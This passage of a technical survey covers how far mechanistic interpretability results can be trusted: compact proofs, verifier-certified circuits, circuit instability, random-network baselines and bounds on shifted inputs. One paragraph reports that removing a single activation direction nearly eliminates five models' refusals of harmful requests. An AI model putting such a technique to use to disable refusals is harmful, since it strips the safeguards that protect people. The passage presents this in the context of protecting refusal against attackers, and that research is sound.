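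The explanation is that the head attends most to the largest number and copies it to the output. Raising a number by one multiplies the attention it gets by about 3.4, almost regardless of the last number in the sequence, where the network gives its answer. Copying is unreliable for numbers up to about 6, but very few sequences have such a small maximum.

The theorem is a lower bound on a network's accuracy over all 16.8 million sequences. Running the network on every sequence proves an exact bound without any explanation. An explanation allows shorter proofs, but their bounds are looser. The table gives averages over the 151 networks.

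| Proof | What it relies on | Operations | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | Nothing about how the network works | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% |
| Cubic | The output is a sum of separate paths, and attention takes a weighted average | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | Also, larger numbers get more attention whatever the last number is | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| Low-rank attention | Also, one simple pattern accounts for nearly all the attention scores | 2²² | 67.5% |
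| Quadratic attention | The same pattern, with a cheaper limit on what it leaves out | 2²¹ | 31.6% |

The cubic proof takes about four million times fewer operations than brute force. Its operation count grows with the cube of the number of possible values, which is 64 here. The proof uses the fact that a weighted average can't exceed its largest item. For the sequence (10, 30, 50, 20), it keeps the largest number and the last one, and checks simpler sequences such as (10, 10, 50, 20) and (30, 30, 50, 20). If the network is right on all the simpler sequences, it is right on the original. The full argument is longer because changing a number also changes the attention weights.

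The reduction in computation grows with the length of the input. For sequences of 20 numbers, brute force would take about 10²¹ times as much computation as training GPT-3. The cubic proof took under two minutes and certified an average accuracy of 88.4%, compared with the networks' estimated accuracy of 99.5%.

The explanation affects the proof, although it doesn't appear in the theorem. A short proof has to assume the worst about everything the explanation leaves out, which Gross and colleagues call pessimal ablation. This is at least as severe as any replacement the network could produce on its own inputs, so researchers don't have to choose an ablation method, unlike in the circuit tests of Miller and colleagues.

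### One step of a proof

We can follow the reasoning of the sub-cubic proofs on one group of sequences. Suppose 50 is the largest number and appears once, and the other three numbers are at most 48. We assume that attention grows by a factor of exactly 3.44 with each step up, and ignore the small effects of position. The following limits are invented, but a proof would compute limits like them from the weights:

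- If the head attended only to the 50, the logit for 50 would be at least 20 above the logit for any wrong answer.
- If it attended only to smaller numbers, a wrong answer would be at most 25 above 50.
- The path that bypasses the head adds at most 5 to a wrong answer's lead.

The argument then has three steps:

1. The 50 gets at least 3.44², or 11.8, times as much attention as any other number. Its share is therefore at least 11.8/(11.8 + 3), or 80%.
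2. A wrong answer's lead is at most −0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 25 + 5 = −6.
3. This is negative, so the network is right on every sequence in the group.

The 50 can be in any of four positions and each of the other three numbers can take 49 values, so these few lines cover 4 × 49³ = 470,596 sequences.

If one of the other numbers is 49, the guaranteed share of attention falls to 53% and the limit on a wrong answer's lead rises to +6, so the proof can't show that the network is right. It counts all 29,404 sequences of this kind as errors, although the network may get most of them right, so a certified accuracy can be far below the real one.

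Another source of slack is that the proof takes several worst cases separately, even if no single sequence produces them all. Suppose two parts of a network both depend on whether the last number is even or odd:

| Last number | First part adds to the right answer's lead | Second part adds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 9 to 11 | −8 | 1 to 3 |
| Odd | −11 to −9 | 12 | 1 to 3 |

The right answer always scores highest, but adding the two parts' separate minimums gives a lower bound of −11 − 8 = −19 on its lead. Gross and colleagues avoid this by moving the first part's average, 10 or −10, into the second part, which then always adds 2. What remains of the first part is at least −1, so the bound becomes 2 − 1 = 1, which is exact. This works when we know from the explanation which quantities barely vary. Without this trick, the sub-cubic proof certified only 34.9% instead of 70.2%.

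### Structureless noise

The attention scores form a table with 64 rows and 64 columns, and the explanation of attention is nearly perfect in the sense that the table's main pattern is about 620 times as strong as the next one. But the network stores matrices whose product is this table, and the shortest proofs are designed to avoid multiplying them out. Those proofs simplify each matrix separately, then have to bound the effect that all the small remainders could have when multiplied together.

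Gross and colleagues could find no structure in these remainders, and they identify such structureless noise as the main obstacle to short proofs. Suppose we multiply four matrices of remainders, and every entry is 0.1 or −0.1 at random. In networks of this size, each entry of the product is a sum of 32³, or 32,768, terms of size 0.0001. Most of them cancel, so the sum is typically about 0.018 in size. If we know only the sizes of the entries, we have to allow for every term having the same sign, so the sum could be as large as 3.3. This worst case is about 180 times the typical one, and each further matrix of the same width would multiply that ratio by 5.7.

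In the trained networks, too, the worst-case limit was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error. Simplifying each matrix on its own gave a useless bound. Better techniques raised the bound to the 31.6% in the table, less than half of what the proof with more multiplication achieved.

Deeper networks have more layers through which such errors can grow. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short, understandable reason why the errors cancel. They suggest settling for heuristic arguments about what noise typically does, but the result would not be a proof.

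*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents compact proofs as a way to assess any mechanistic explanation, by turning the explanation into a program that computes a worst-case bound. This has some support, since among proofs that rely on the simple attention pattern, networks that fit the pattern better got tighter bounds. In the family of proofs with the clearest trend, the fit explained 41% of the variation. A short proof with a high bound is therefore good evidence for an explanation. A low bound is harder to interpret, because the explanation may be wrong, the noise may be hard to bound, or there may be a better argument that no one has found.

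These networks are much simpler than a language model, and the proofs led to no qualitatively new insights about them. Wu and colleagues have since applied the approach to networks trained on group operations, which include modular addition.

### Circuits that provably match a network near given images

A more automated approach uses neural network verifiers, programs that compute guaranteed limits on a network's output over a whole region of inputs. Suppose a neuron adds 0.5 × ReLU(x₁ − x₂) to the output, and we want to leave it out of a circuit. If x₁ is within 0.1 of 0.3 and x₂ is within 0.1 of 0.2, then x₁ − x₂ lies between −0.1 and 0.3, so the neuron adds between 0 and 0.15. If we tolerate a change of up to 0.2 in the output, we can remove the neuron for every input in this region. If x₁ and x₂ can each vary by 0.2 instead, the neuron can add up to 0.25 and we have to keep it.

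Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, build circuits by repeating this kind of check. They join the full network and the circuit into one network with a shared input, so that an existing verifier, α,β-CROWN, can limit the difference between their outputs. For image classifiers, the search works as follows:

1. Take three images of one class that the network classifies correctly. Around each, define a region containing every image whose pixels all differ from the original by at most a fixed amount.
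2. Start with the whole network as the circuit, then remove one component by setting its activation to zero.
3. Run the verifier to check whether the circuit's logit for the correct class stays within a set tolerance of the full network's logit throughout all three regions.
4. If the verifier proves this, leave the component out. Otherwise put it back, and try the next one.

A second version of the check keeps the three images fixed and varies what replaces the missing components. The circuit has to stay within the tolerance for every set of activations that those components could have for inputs from a given region. This rules out a circuit that works only with one replacement, such as zeros.

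Hadad and colleagues used four small networks. Three are classifiers, one each for handwritten digits (MNIST), everyday objects (CIFAR-10) and German traffic signs (GTSRB). The fourth, TaxiNet, uses runway images to estimate a number for steering a taxiing aircraft, so they compared its output directly. The largest network has about 270,000 weights, judging by its layer sizes. For comparison, they ran the search without a verifier, testing each circuit only on the three original images, and then checked the results with the verifier.

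| Network | Components | Time per proven circuit: varying the image | Time per proven circuit: varying the replacements | Ordinary circuits that pass: varying the image | Ordinary circuits that pass: varying the replacements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TaxiNet | 8 filters | 3 minutes | 3 minutes | 9.5% | 57–63% |
| MNIST | 31 neurons | 10 minutes | 12 minutes | 19.2% | 56–58% |
| GTSRB | 48 filters | 17 minutes | 48 minutes | 27.6% | 38–41% |
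| CIFAR-10 | 72 filters | 50 minutes | 90 minutes | 46.5% | 33–46% |

The ordinary search took less than a second per circuit. When the images varied, the proven circuits were only slightly larger, averaging 15.8 neurons on MNIST compared with 12.6 for the ordinary search.

These results don't show that sampling is unreliable. The ordinary search tested each circuit only on the three images it was fitted to, never on altered versions of them. A circuit also fails the verifier's check if it exceeds the tolerance anywhere in the region. If it does so on only a tiny fraction of the altered images, a random sample of them could correctly show that the circuit is almost always accurate.

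The proof for each circuit also covers only inputs close to three particular images, and another three images of the same digit get their own circuit. None of these circuits explains how the network recognises a 7 in general.

Hadad and colleagues can also prove a minimum size for a circuit. Suppose the network fails the check when we remove component A, and also when we remove B and C together. Every circuit that passes must then contain A and at least one of B and C, so it has at least two components. This reasoning only works if adding components to a passing circuit can't make it fail. They prove that this holds when the check covers both images and replacements, under certain conditions on the regions. On MNIST, they tried removing up to three neurons at a time, and some of the circuits they found matched the resulting minimum. By contrast, He and colleagues had to test every smaller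 circuit to rule it out.

Verification is slow because the general problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case quickly. Hadad and colleagues limited each query to 45 seconds of search, and between 1% and 5% of the checks on ordinary circuits ended without an answer. They report that current verifiers can handle some networks with millions of weights, but that transformers remain a major challenge, and GPT-2 Small, a transformer, has over a hundred million weights.

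### What each kind of proof covers

People may describe all these results as proofs about every input, but they support different conclusions.

| What the proof covers | Example | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Every input in a finite set | The network is right on all 470,596 sequences in the worked example | Sequences outside that group |
| Every input near given ones | An MNIST circuit stays within the tolerance around three images | All other images |
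| An average over a population | A network is right on at least 95.3% of the 16.8 million sequences | Whether it is right on the other 4.7% |

The average in the last row comes from adding up groups like the one in the first row, so a proof by groups can be more useful than the average alone. If people will mostly use the network on sequences from certified groups, we can give those groups more weight and get a bound for that use without a new proof.

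### Proof compared with sampling

Sampling usually gives a better bound on an average. If we ran one of the four-number networks on 2,000 random sequences, we would expect about two errors. By the rule for rare failures, we could then say with 95% confidence that its accuracy is at least 99.7%. The cubic proof guarantees at least 95.3%, and someone first had to understand the network and work out the argument. The proof takes fewer operations than the 2,000 runs and has no 5% chance of error, but few people would accept a bound 4.4 points lower to remove that chance, especially since a larger sample could make the chance much smaller with little extra work.

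Sampling also scales far better than proof, because a larger network needs more compute per run but not more inputs. As networks grow, proofs get longer or their bounds get looser, and so far researchers have proved useful bounds only for very small networks.

Proof is better than random testing when a single failure matters. Millions of random tests can miss a failure that someone might find by searching deliberately, whereas a proof over a region of inputs rules out every failure in that region. We can also keep revising an explanation and proving claims about it without needing fresh test data.

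A proof still depends on the assumption that its mathematics describes the program people run. Computers round the result of each operation, but Gross and colleagues reason about exact real numbers and leave the effect of rounding to future work.

Verification and sampling can also be combined. Suppose someone proposes one circuit for all images of a digit. We could fix the circuit first, then draw 738 new images of that digit and run the verifier on the region around each. An image scores 1 if the verifier proves that the circuit stays within the tolerance throughout the region, and 0 if it finds a failure or runs out of time. The average score minus Hoeffding's margin of 5 percentage points is, with 95% confidence, a lower bound on the share of images around which the circuit never fails. At 45 seconds per query, this would take at most about nine hours.

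## What a guaranteed score leaves open

Suppose the three-head IOI circuit passes its test, so we can say with 95% confidence that its true recovery is at least 0.90. Another batch of prompts could still have led the search to three different heads. Other parts of GPT-2 Small, or a network with random weights, might contain a circuit that scores as well. The score could also drop on sentences from outside the tested population. The bound would still be correct in each case, because it covers only one frozen explanation on one population, so each possibility needs a separate check.

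### Would another sample have given the same explanation?

A search returns whichever candidate does best on its data. If two circuits have true scores of 0.950 and 0.949, each will win about half the time. Either would pass a holdout test with a threshold of 0.90, so passing doesn't show that the search would return the same circuit again.

In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) measured how much circuits change from sample to sample. They searched GPT-2 Small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B for circuits that do IOI, complete a range of years, or make a verb agree with its subject. The search estimates each connection's effect on the output, averages it over the prompts and keeps the most important connections. They repeated the search on 100 bootstrap resamples, which are datasets made by drawing prompts from the original at random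 with replacement. They compared pairs of circuits using the Jaccard index, the number of connections in both circuits divided by the number in at least one.

The average index was 0.56, which means two circuits of 100 connections each would share about 72. With new datasets from the same sources instead of resamples, the index was 0.79, or about 88 shared connections. This is surprising, since new datasets also differ from one another by chance. The reason may be that a resample contains only about 63% of the original prompts and repeats some of them, so it carries less information than a new dataset of the same size. New datasets are therefore the better test if a script can generate prompts.

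The circuits vary partly because a connection's effect differs from prompt to prompt. In exact calculations on GPT-2 Small, the effect's standard deviation across prompts was typically about half its mean. With a common fast approximation, it often exceeded the mean. If the standard deviation equals the mean, an average over 100 prompts has a standard error of 10% of the mean, so a different sample of prompts can easily change which of several similarly important connections make the cut-off.

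Changing the search settings also changed the circuits. On IOI with the instruction-tuned Llama model, one of seven settings produced a circuit that shared only one connection with the most typical of the seven circuits, out of 14 in the two combined. But all seven circuits disagreed with the full model on at least 69% of prompts, so a test of their scores would already have rejected them. The year-range circuits matched the full model better, with most disagreeing on about 20% of prompts. One setting's circuit shared three connections with the most typical year-range circuit, out of 35 in the two combined.

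Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable if the average index over at least 100 resamples is above 0.8.

### Two analysts and one model

*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) studied the choice of settings on a larger scale. The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to describe the system's general logic. If a provider uses a circuit for this, a second analyst with the same model and software should reach a compatible description.

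Mahale searched for IOI circuits in GPT-2 Small with 15,840 combinations of settings taken from published implementations, including the search method, the ablation method, the score and the sample of prompts. A fixed program turned each circuit into a short statement, for example that the behaviour depends mainly on early layers and involves many components. About half the combinations found no circuit that met the required threshold. Among the 7,561 that found one, two chosen at random gave different statements 73% of the time. The most common statement (41% of the total) placed the behaviour in early layers, and the next most common (28%) placed it in late layers.

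Some of this disagreement comes from differences in circuit size. The circuits ranged from 10 to 10,000 connections, and a 10-connection circuit that lies entirely inside a 200-connection one has a Jaccard index of only 0.05 with it. The median index of 0.04 is therefore weaker evidence of disagreement than it seems. When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size and kept only the layers in the statement, the disagreement fell to 27%. Random circuits of the same sizes disagreed 38% of the time, so the search did better than chance, but two analysts would still often contradict each other.

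Using the same prompts for every search lowered the disagreement only from 73.2% to 73.1%, while using the same score lowered it to 59%. In this study the sample of prompts mattered far less than the analyst's choices, so neither a larger sample nor resampling with the settings held fixed would do much about the disagreement those choices cause. The exact percentages depend on which settings Mahale included, because each setting counts equally, and the study covers one model and one task.

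Mahale found that the circuits' behaviour agreed barely more often than chance would predict. This counts against the objection that different circuits may carry out the same computation, which would make the disagreement only about wording.

### Reporting a set of labels

Yan and colleagues suggest reporting several labels for a neuron when the data don't clearly favour one:

1. Make 100 bootstrap resamples of the images.
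2. Run the labelling method on each and count how often each label wins.
3. Starting with the most frequent winner, add labels to the set until they account for at least 95 of the 100 runs.

In a test of this approach on an image classifier, the labelling method NetDissect gave fairly stable, concrete labels. Labels from a second method, CLIP-Dissect, varied more and included abstract ones such as "fostering" and "bibliographic". The sets are a useful way to show how closely matched the competing labels were.

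Yan and colleagues also state a theorem about the probability that the set contains the best label. The theorem assumes that this label is on the list and that its true score is at least Δ higher than any other label's. From Δ they derive p, an upper bound on the chance that one run picks the wrong label, and they treat the 100 runs as independent.

The formula has an error. If the set accounts for 95 runs, it can leave out the best label only if at least 95 runs picked a wrong one, so the proof needs the chance that at most 94 runs are wrong. With p = 0.1, that chance is practically 100%. The theorem in the main text instead gives the chance that at most 4 runs are wrong, which is 2.4%, and the version at the end of the proof gives the chance that at most 4 are right, which is practically 0%.

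Correcting the sum wouldn't be enough, because the runs aren't independent. All 100 resamples come from one dataset, and if that dataset clearly favours "wolf" over the better label "dog", nearly all the resamples will too. Suppose one dataset in a hundred is this misleading and the rest clearly favour "dog". The set then leaves out "dog" about 1% of the time, however many resamples we make. With p = 0.01, the main-text formula gives a chance of no more than 0.3% that "dog" is left out, and the corrected sum gives practically zero.

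The procedure may still work reasonably well. If only two labels are in contention and "dog" is barely better, at least 95% of resamples will favour "wolf" when the original dataset favours it by at least 1.645 standard errors. That happens about 5% of the time, so the set contains "dog" about 95% of the time. With many labels of similar quality, the set could leave out the best one more often, because the last few runs may be spread over many labels.

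The union bound gives a valid set without resampling or any assumption about Δ. If all observed scores are within r of the true ones, the best label's observed score is at most 2r below the highest observed score. We can therefore report every label within 2r of the highest observed score. In the earlier example of 1,000 labels and 10,000 images, 2r is 4.6 points. For a neuron that rarely fires, this set could include most of the rare concepts on the list, unless we draw extra images on which the neuron fires.

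### Certified stability

*Certified Circuits* (2026) instead guarantees that a limited number of changes to the dataset would not alter which components a circuit includes. The method runs an existing search on many random subsets of the examples and keeps only the components whose inclusion is stable.

A simple example shows how random subsets can support such a guarantee. Suppose each subset includes each example with probability 5%, and the search selects a certain head in 90% of subsets. If someone replaces three examples, about 86% of subsets contain none of the three, and the search gives the same result on those. The replacement can therefore lower the head's share by at most about 14 points, to 76%. If the rule is to keep every head selected in more than half the subsets, the head stays in the circuit. In practice we estimate the 90% from a finite number of subsets, which adds a small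 chance of error.

This protects against a few mislabelled or unusual examples. It doesn't show that a new sample would give the same circuit, because a new sample replaces every example.

If we can generate new samples, we can bound the stability of the whole search directly. We draw two fresh batches of prompts, run the search on each, and record whether the results match by a criterion set beforehand, such as the same heads or a Jaccard index of at least 0.8. If 20 such pairs, which take 40 runs, all match, the rule for rare failures gives 95% confidence that the mismatch rate is at most about 15%. Comparing 20 runs with one another would give 190 pairs, but the pairs would not be independent, so the rule wouldn't apply.

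Stability alone says nothing about accuracy. A program that labels every neuron "dogs" is perfectly stable.

### Would the method explain a network that has learned nothing?

The 2009 analysis of a dead salmon's brain scan went wrong because it tested many regions without correcting for how many it tested. A union bound or a holdout prevents that error.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also describes a version of the problem that neither would prevent. Its experiment with an untrained BERT included a probe, a small classifier trained to predict from the network's activations whether a film review is positive. The probe did better than chance on sentences it had not seen in training. Even in a random network, each word has its own pattern of numbers, and some of that pattern survives the random layers. The probe can learn which patterns tend to appear in positive reviews. The probe's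 accuracy would hold up on any number of new sentences, but it isn't evidence that BERT has learned about sentiment.

Neuron labels can mislead in the same way. A neuron with random weights may happen to respond to bright images, so the label "fires on snow" could score well on held-out photographs. The label would correctly describe when the neuron fires, though the network has learned nothing about snow.

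The check is to apply the same method to random networks:

1. Make B copies of the network with new random weights.
2. Run the complete method on each copy, including the search, and record the score of the explanation it finds.
3. Count the copies that score at least as high as the trained network.
4. Compute p = (1 + that count) / (B + 1).

If 3 of 100 copies match or beat the trained network, p is 4/101, or about 0.04. The test is valid because, if training made no difference to the score, the trained network would be equally likely to hold any rank among the 101. Step 2 has to repeat the search for each copy, because if we only rescored the trained network's explanation on the copies, only the trained network's score would benefit from the search.

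The paper tries the test on three kinds of probe, using 100 random copies for each. For film reviews, every layer of the trained BERT scored well above chance, but no layer was distinguishable from the random copies. For parts of speech, such as noun and verb, only the middle layers beat the copies. The other layers may still contain this information, because much of it is available from the individual words and random layers can pass it on.

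The third probe predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names, using the small language model Pythia-160m. Here the random copies kept the trained word embeddings (the numbers that represent each word before the first layer), and only the later layers were random. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in location. After the random layers, this fell to about 38%. In its final layers, the trained model scored higher than the random copies by about 25 standard deviations of the copies' scores.

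The choice of random network determines what the comparison tests. Randomising all the weights tests whether training helped at all, while keeping the trained embeddings and randomising the rest tests whether the later layers add anything. Partly trained copies are a harder comparison and can show whether a feature appeared late in training. The paper recommends reporting which comparison was used, since an explanation might pass one and fail another.

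Passing the test shows that the method scores higher on the trained network than on random ones. The explanation may still be wrong in important ways, because almost any description that reflects what the network learned could pass. Failing is also inconclusive. In the film-review experiment, the later layers moved further above the random copies, and a larger study might have found a difference.

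### Do rival explanations score as well?

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) looked for every explanation of some very small networks. One network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. XOR can be built from simpler logical steps in several ways. For example, a network could check that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1, or check separately for "first but not second" and "second but not first".

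The researchers tried every possible circuit and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. They then found an average of 536 ways to interpret each circuit's neurons as logical steps, or about 45,500 in total. They also worked in the other direction, starting with the two versions of XOR above and looking for places in the network that matched each step under interchange interventions. Both versions fitted perfectly, and together they had 159 possible matches.

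The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two to five neurons, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several logical functions at once reduced the number, but going beyond about four functions did not reduce it further.

These counts probably overstate the problem for larger models. XOR has only four possible inputs, apart from the small amount of noise added in training, so an explanation has few cases to match. Some circuits may also differ only by a neuron that does nothing useful. However, the problem also occurs outside logical functions. In a larger network that tells handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

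### Why more data does not help

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives an example small enough to check by hand. A network copies its input X, which is 0 or 1, to two neurons, A and B. It outputs 1 if either neuron is 1. We consider three circuits, and for each one we set any neuron outside it to 0.

| Test | Network's output | Circuit with A only | Circuit with B only | Circuit with both |
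|---|---|---|---|---|
| X = 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| X = 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| X = 0, set A to 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| X = 0, set B to 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| X = 1, set A to 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

If we test only with ordinary inputs, all three circuits have a true score of 1. More of these inputs would make our estimates of the scores more precise, but wouldn't help us choose between the circuits, because their true scores are equal. Preferring the smallest circuit doesn't identify a single circuit either, because A and B play identical roles.

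Changing the tests helps, because once we also set A or B to 1 while X is 0, only the circuit with both neurons is always right. Adding new kinds of tests can reduce the number of perfect candidates but never increase it. In a large network, though, nobody knows in advance which interventions will separate the candidates.

He and colleagues prove a similar result for whole networks. They construct two networks, one with feedback loops and one a simple chain. For every input, both networks have the same probability of producing each output after two steps, so tests that only set the input and read the output at that point cannot tell them apart, however many are run. If the tests also record one internal unit, about 17 trials give odds of roughly 20 to 1 in favour of the right network.

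After finding one explanation, we can search for a rival. For the three-head IOI circuit, we could exclude heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 and repeat the search. If another set passes the same threshold on fresh prompts, we should report both. The claim that the three heads are *enough* would still be true, but we could no longer say that the model relies on them alone. If the search finds no rival, one may still exist unless we can rule out every other set.

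A demanding test can sometimes leave a single explanation if the class of explanations is narrow enough. He and colleagues used interchange interventions to test every pair of attention heads in five models built like GPT-2 Small. In each model, exactly one pair succeeded more than 90% of the time.

### Does an explanation have to be unique?

Méloux and colleagues discuss a pragmatic view, on which an explanation is good if it helps people predict or control the model. On this view, several explanations of the same model can be good. They mention that physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics that describe different underlying quantities but make the same predictions.

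Work on refusal by He and colleagues supports this view. In each of five language models, they found a direction in the activations that affects whether the model refuses harmful requests. The models refused 65–91% of 572 such requests without intervention, and at most 1.4% with the direction removed. One working direction is enough for controlling refusal, even if others exist. But someone who wants to stop attackers from disabling refusal needs to know about the others too, because attackers might use another direction if only one is protected.

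Rival circuits also differ from the two formulations of mechanics because they can make different predictions about tests that nobody has run. In the table, the circuit with only A implies that setting A to 0 will turn off the output when X is 1, but B keeps the output on. An engineer who trusted this circuit would fail to switch off the behaviour, even though the circuit scored perfectly on every ordinary input. Uniqueness therefore matters less than whether the remaining rivals agree about the intended use. If they disagree, the test should include that use.

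### Models that behave alike

Even a unique explanation of one model may not apply to another. He et al. trained 30 small networks to track whether a sequence of bits contains an odd number of ones. All 30 were always right, but the smallest set of units that carried the answer had two units in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in the remaining one. On IOI, GPT-2 Small and the five similar models were all 98.9–99.8% accurate, but GPT-2 Small needed three heads and the others needed two. To recall capital cities, a model with 1.5 billion parameters needed two heads, while a smaller and a larger model from the same family each needed three.

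A different count doesn't always mean a very different mechanism. The count depends on a threshold, so a small change in one pair's success rate can change it from two to three. In one language model, with the threshold at 0.95, the count went from two to three and back during the second half of training. Still, these results are a good reason to test an explanation again after retraining or replacing a model, even if its accuracy hasn't changed.

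### Does the score survive a change of inputs?

Bolukbasi and colleagues described an early failure in 2021. Some neurons in BERT seemed to encode a single concept, but the concept changed when the researchers used sentences from a different dataset. This can easily happen if a neuron responds to several things. For example, a neuron that fires on both dates and song titles would look like a date neuron in a collection of legal documents, and the label "dates" could pass any holdout test on those documents.

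Later studies have found similar problems. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites work in which circuits and sparse autoencoder features often failed in new settings. *Certified Circuits* reports better results for its stable circuits on ImageNet photographs and four image datasets from other distributions. Across its experiments, these circuits were up to 56% more accurate than ordinary ones and had up to 80% fewer components. The improvement on new distributions was measured in experiments but is not guaranteed, because the certificate covers only small changes to the data used to find the circuits.

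In the variance study by Méloux and colleagues, circuits found on paraphrased prompts had an average Jaccard index of 0.80. This is encouraging, but they ran a new search on each set of paraphrases. To find out whether an existing circuit still works, we have to freeze it and score it on the paraphrases.

They also varied the interventions by adding different amounts of noise to the prompts' embeddings in GPT-2 Small. The circuits changed with the amount of noise, and their overlap varied most at a noise level of about 0.2. A guarantee for one kind of intervention therefore may not hold for another, just as a guarantee for one kind of input may not hold for other inputs.

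### Extending a bound to new inputs

If we know enough about how the inputs will change, we can sometimes adjust an existing bound. Let L be a lower bound on the true score for the old population.

| What we assume about the new population | Lower bound on the new true score | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No input is more than w times as common as before | 1 − w(1 − L) | L = 0.95 and w = 2 give 0.90 |
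| A share ε of inputs is completely new, and the rest follow the old population | (1 − ε)L | L = 0.95 and ε = 0.1 give 0.855 |
| Only the proportions of known groups change | The average of the groups' own lower bounds, weighted by the new proportions | Bounds of 0.95 and 0.85, in proportions of 1 to 3, give 0.875 |

To see why the first bound holds, suppose a circuit fails on 5% of inputs. If no input becomes more than twice as common, the failure rate can at most double, to 10%. The second bound assumes the worst case, in which the explanation fails on every new input.

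The first rule also limits how badly an explanation can do on a particular group. If a group makes up 10% of the old population, considering that group alone makes its inputs ten times as common. A true score of at least 0.98 therefore guarantees at least 0.80 on any such group, but it guarantees nothing for a group that makes up 2%.

Groups are useful when we expect a specific change, for example in how often each order of the two names appears in IOI prompts. Suppose a circuit scores 0.98 with one order and 0.88 with the other. Its average is 0.93 if both orders are equally common, but 0.89 if the harder order makes up 90% of prompts, which would miss a threshold of 0.90. With 1,000 prompts for each order, we can be 95% confident that both true scores are at most 0.043 below their observed values. These two bounds give a lower bound on the average score for any mixture of the orders, as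 long as the prompts within each order don't change.

We can use any valid lower bound on a true score as L, including one from a union bound, a holdout, a confidence sequence or a proof, but not a selective p-value.

If we know exactly how much more or less common each input will be, we can also reweight the old test results, as in failure-directed sampling. The margin then grows in proportion to the largest weight. With 2,000 inputs and a largest weight of 2, it rises from 3.0 to 6.1 points.

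All these rules require the old and new populations to overlap. For prompts generated by a script, we can calculate w because we set the probabilities ourselves. For natural text we usually have to estimate it, and comparing a sample from each population can miss a rare kind of input that has become much more common.

A seemingly modest change can also make w enormous. When Asiaee raised the chance of replacing each of 256 units in the digit network from 0.1 to 0.5, replacing all 256 at once became 5²⁵⁶ (about 10¹⁷⁹) times as likely. Replacing them all was still extremely rare, but the first rule gives no useful bound when w is this large.

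New sentence templates do not overlap with the templates in the IOI claim, so no amount of data from the old templates gives a bound for the new ones. Sampling from the new population does give a bound, and it needs no assumption about what has changed. For a model in regular use, we could draw a random sample of its inputs each month and score the frozen explanation on them. A margin of 5 points with 95% confidence takes 738 independent inputs for a single month. For all twelve margins in a year to hold together with 95% confidence, each month needs 1,235.
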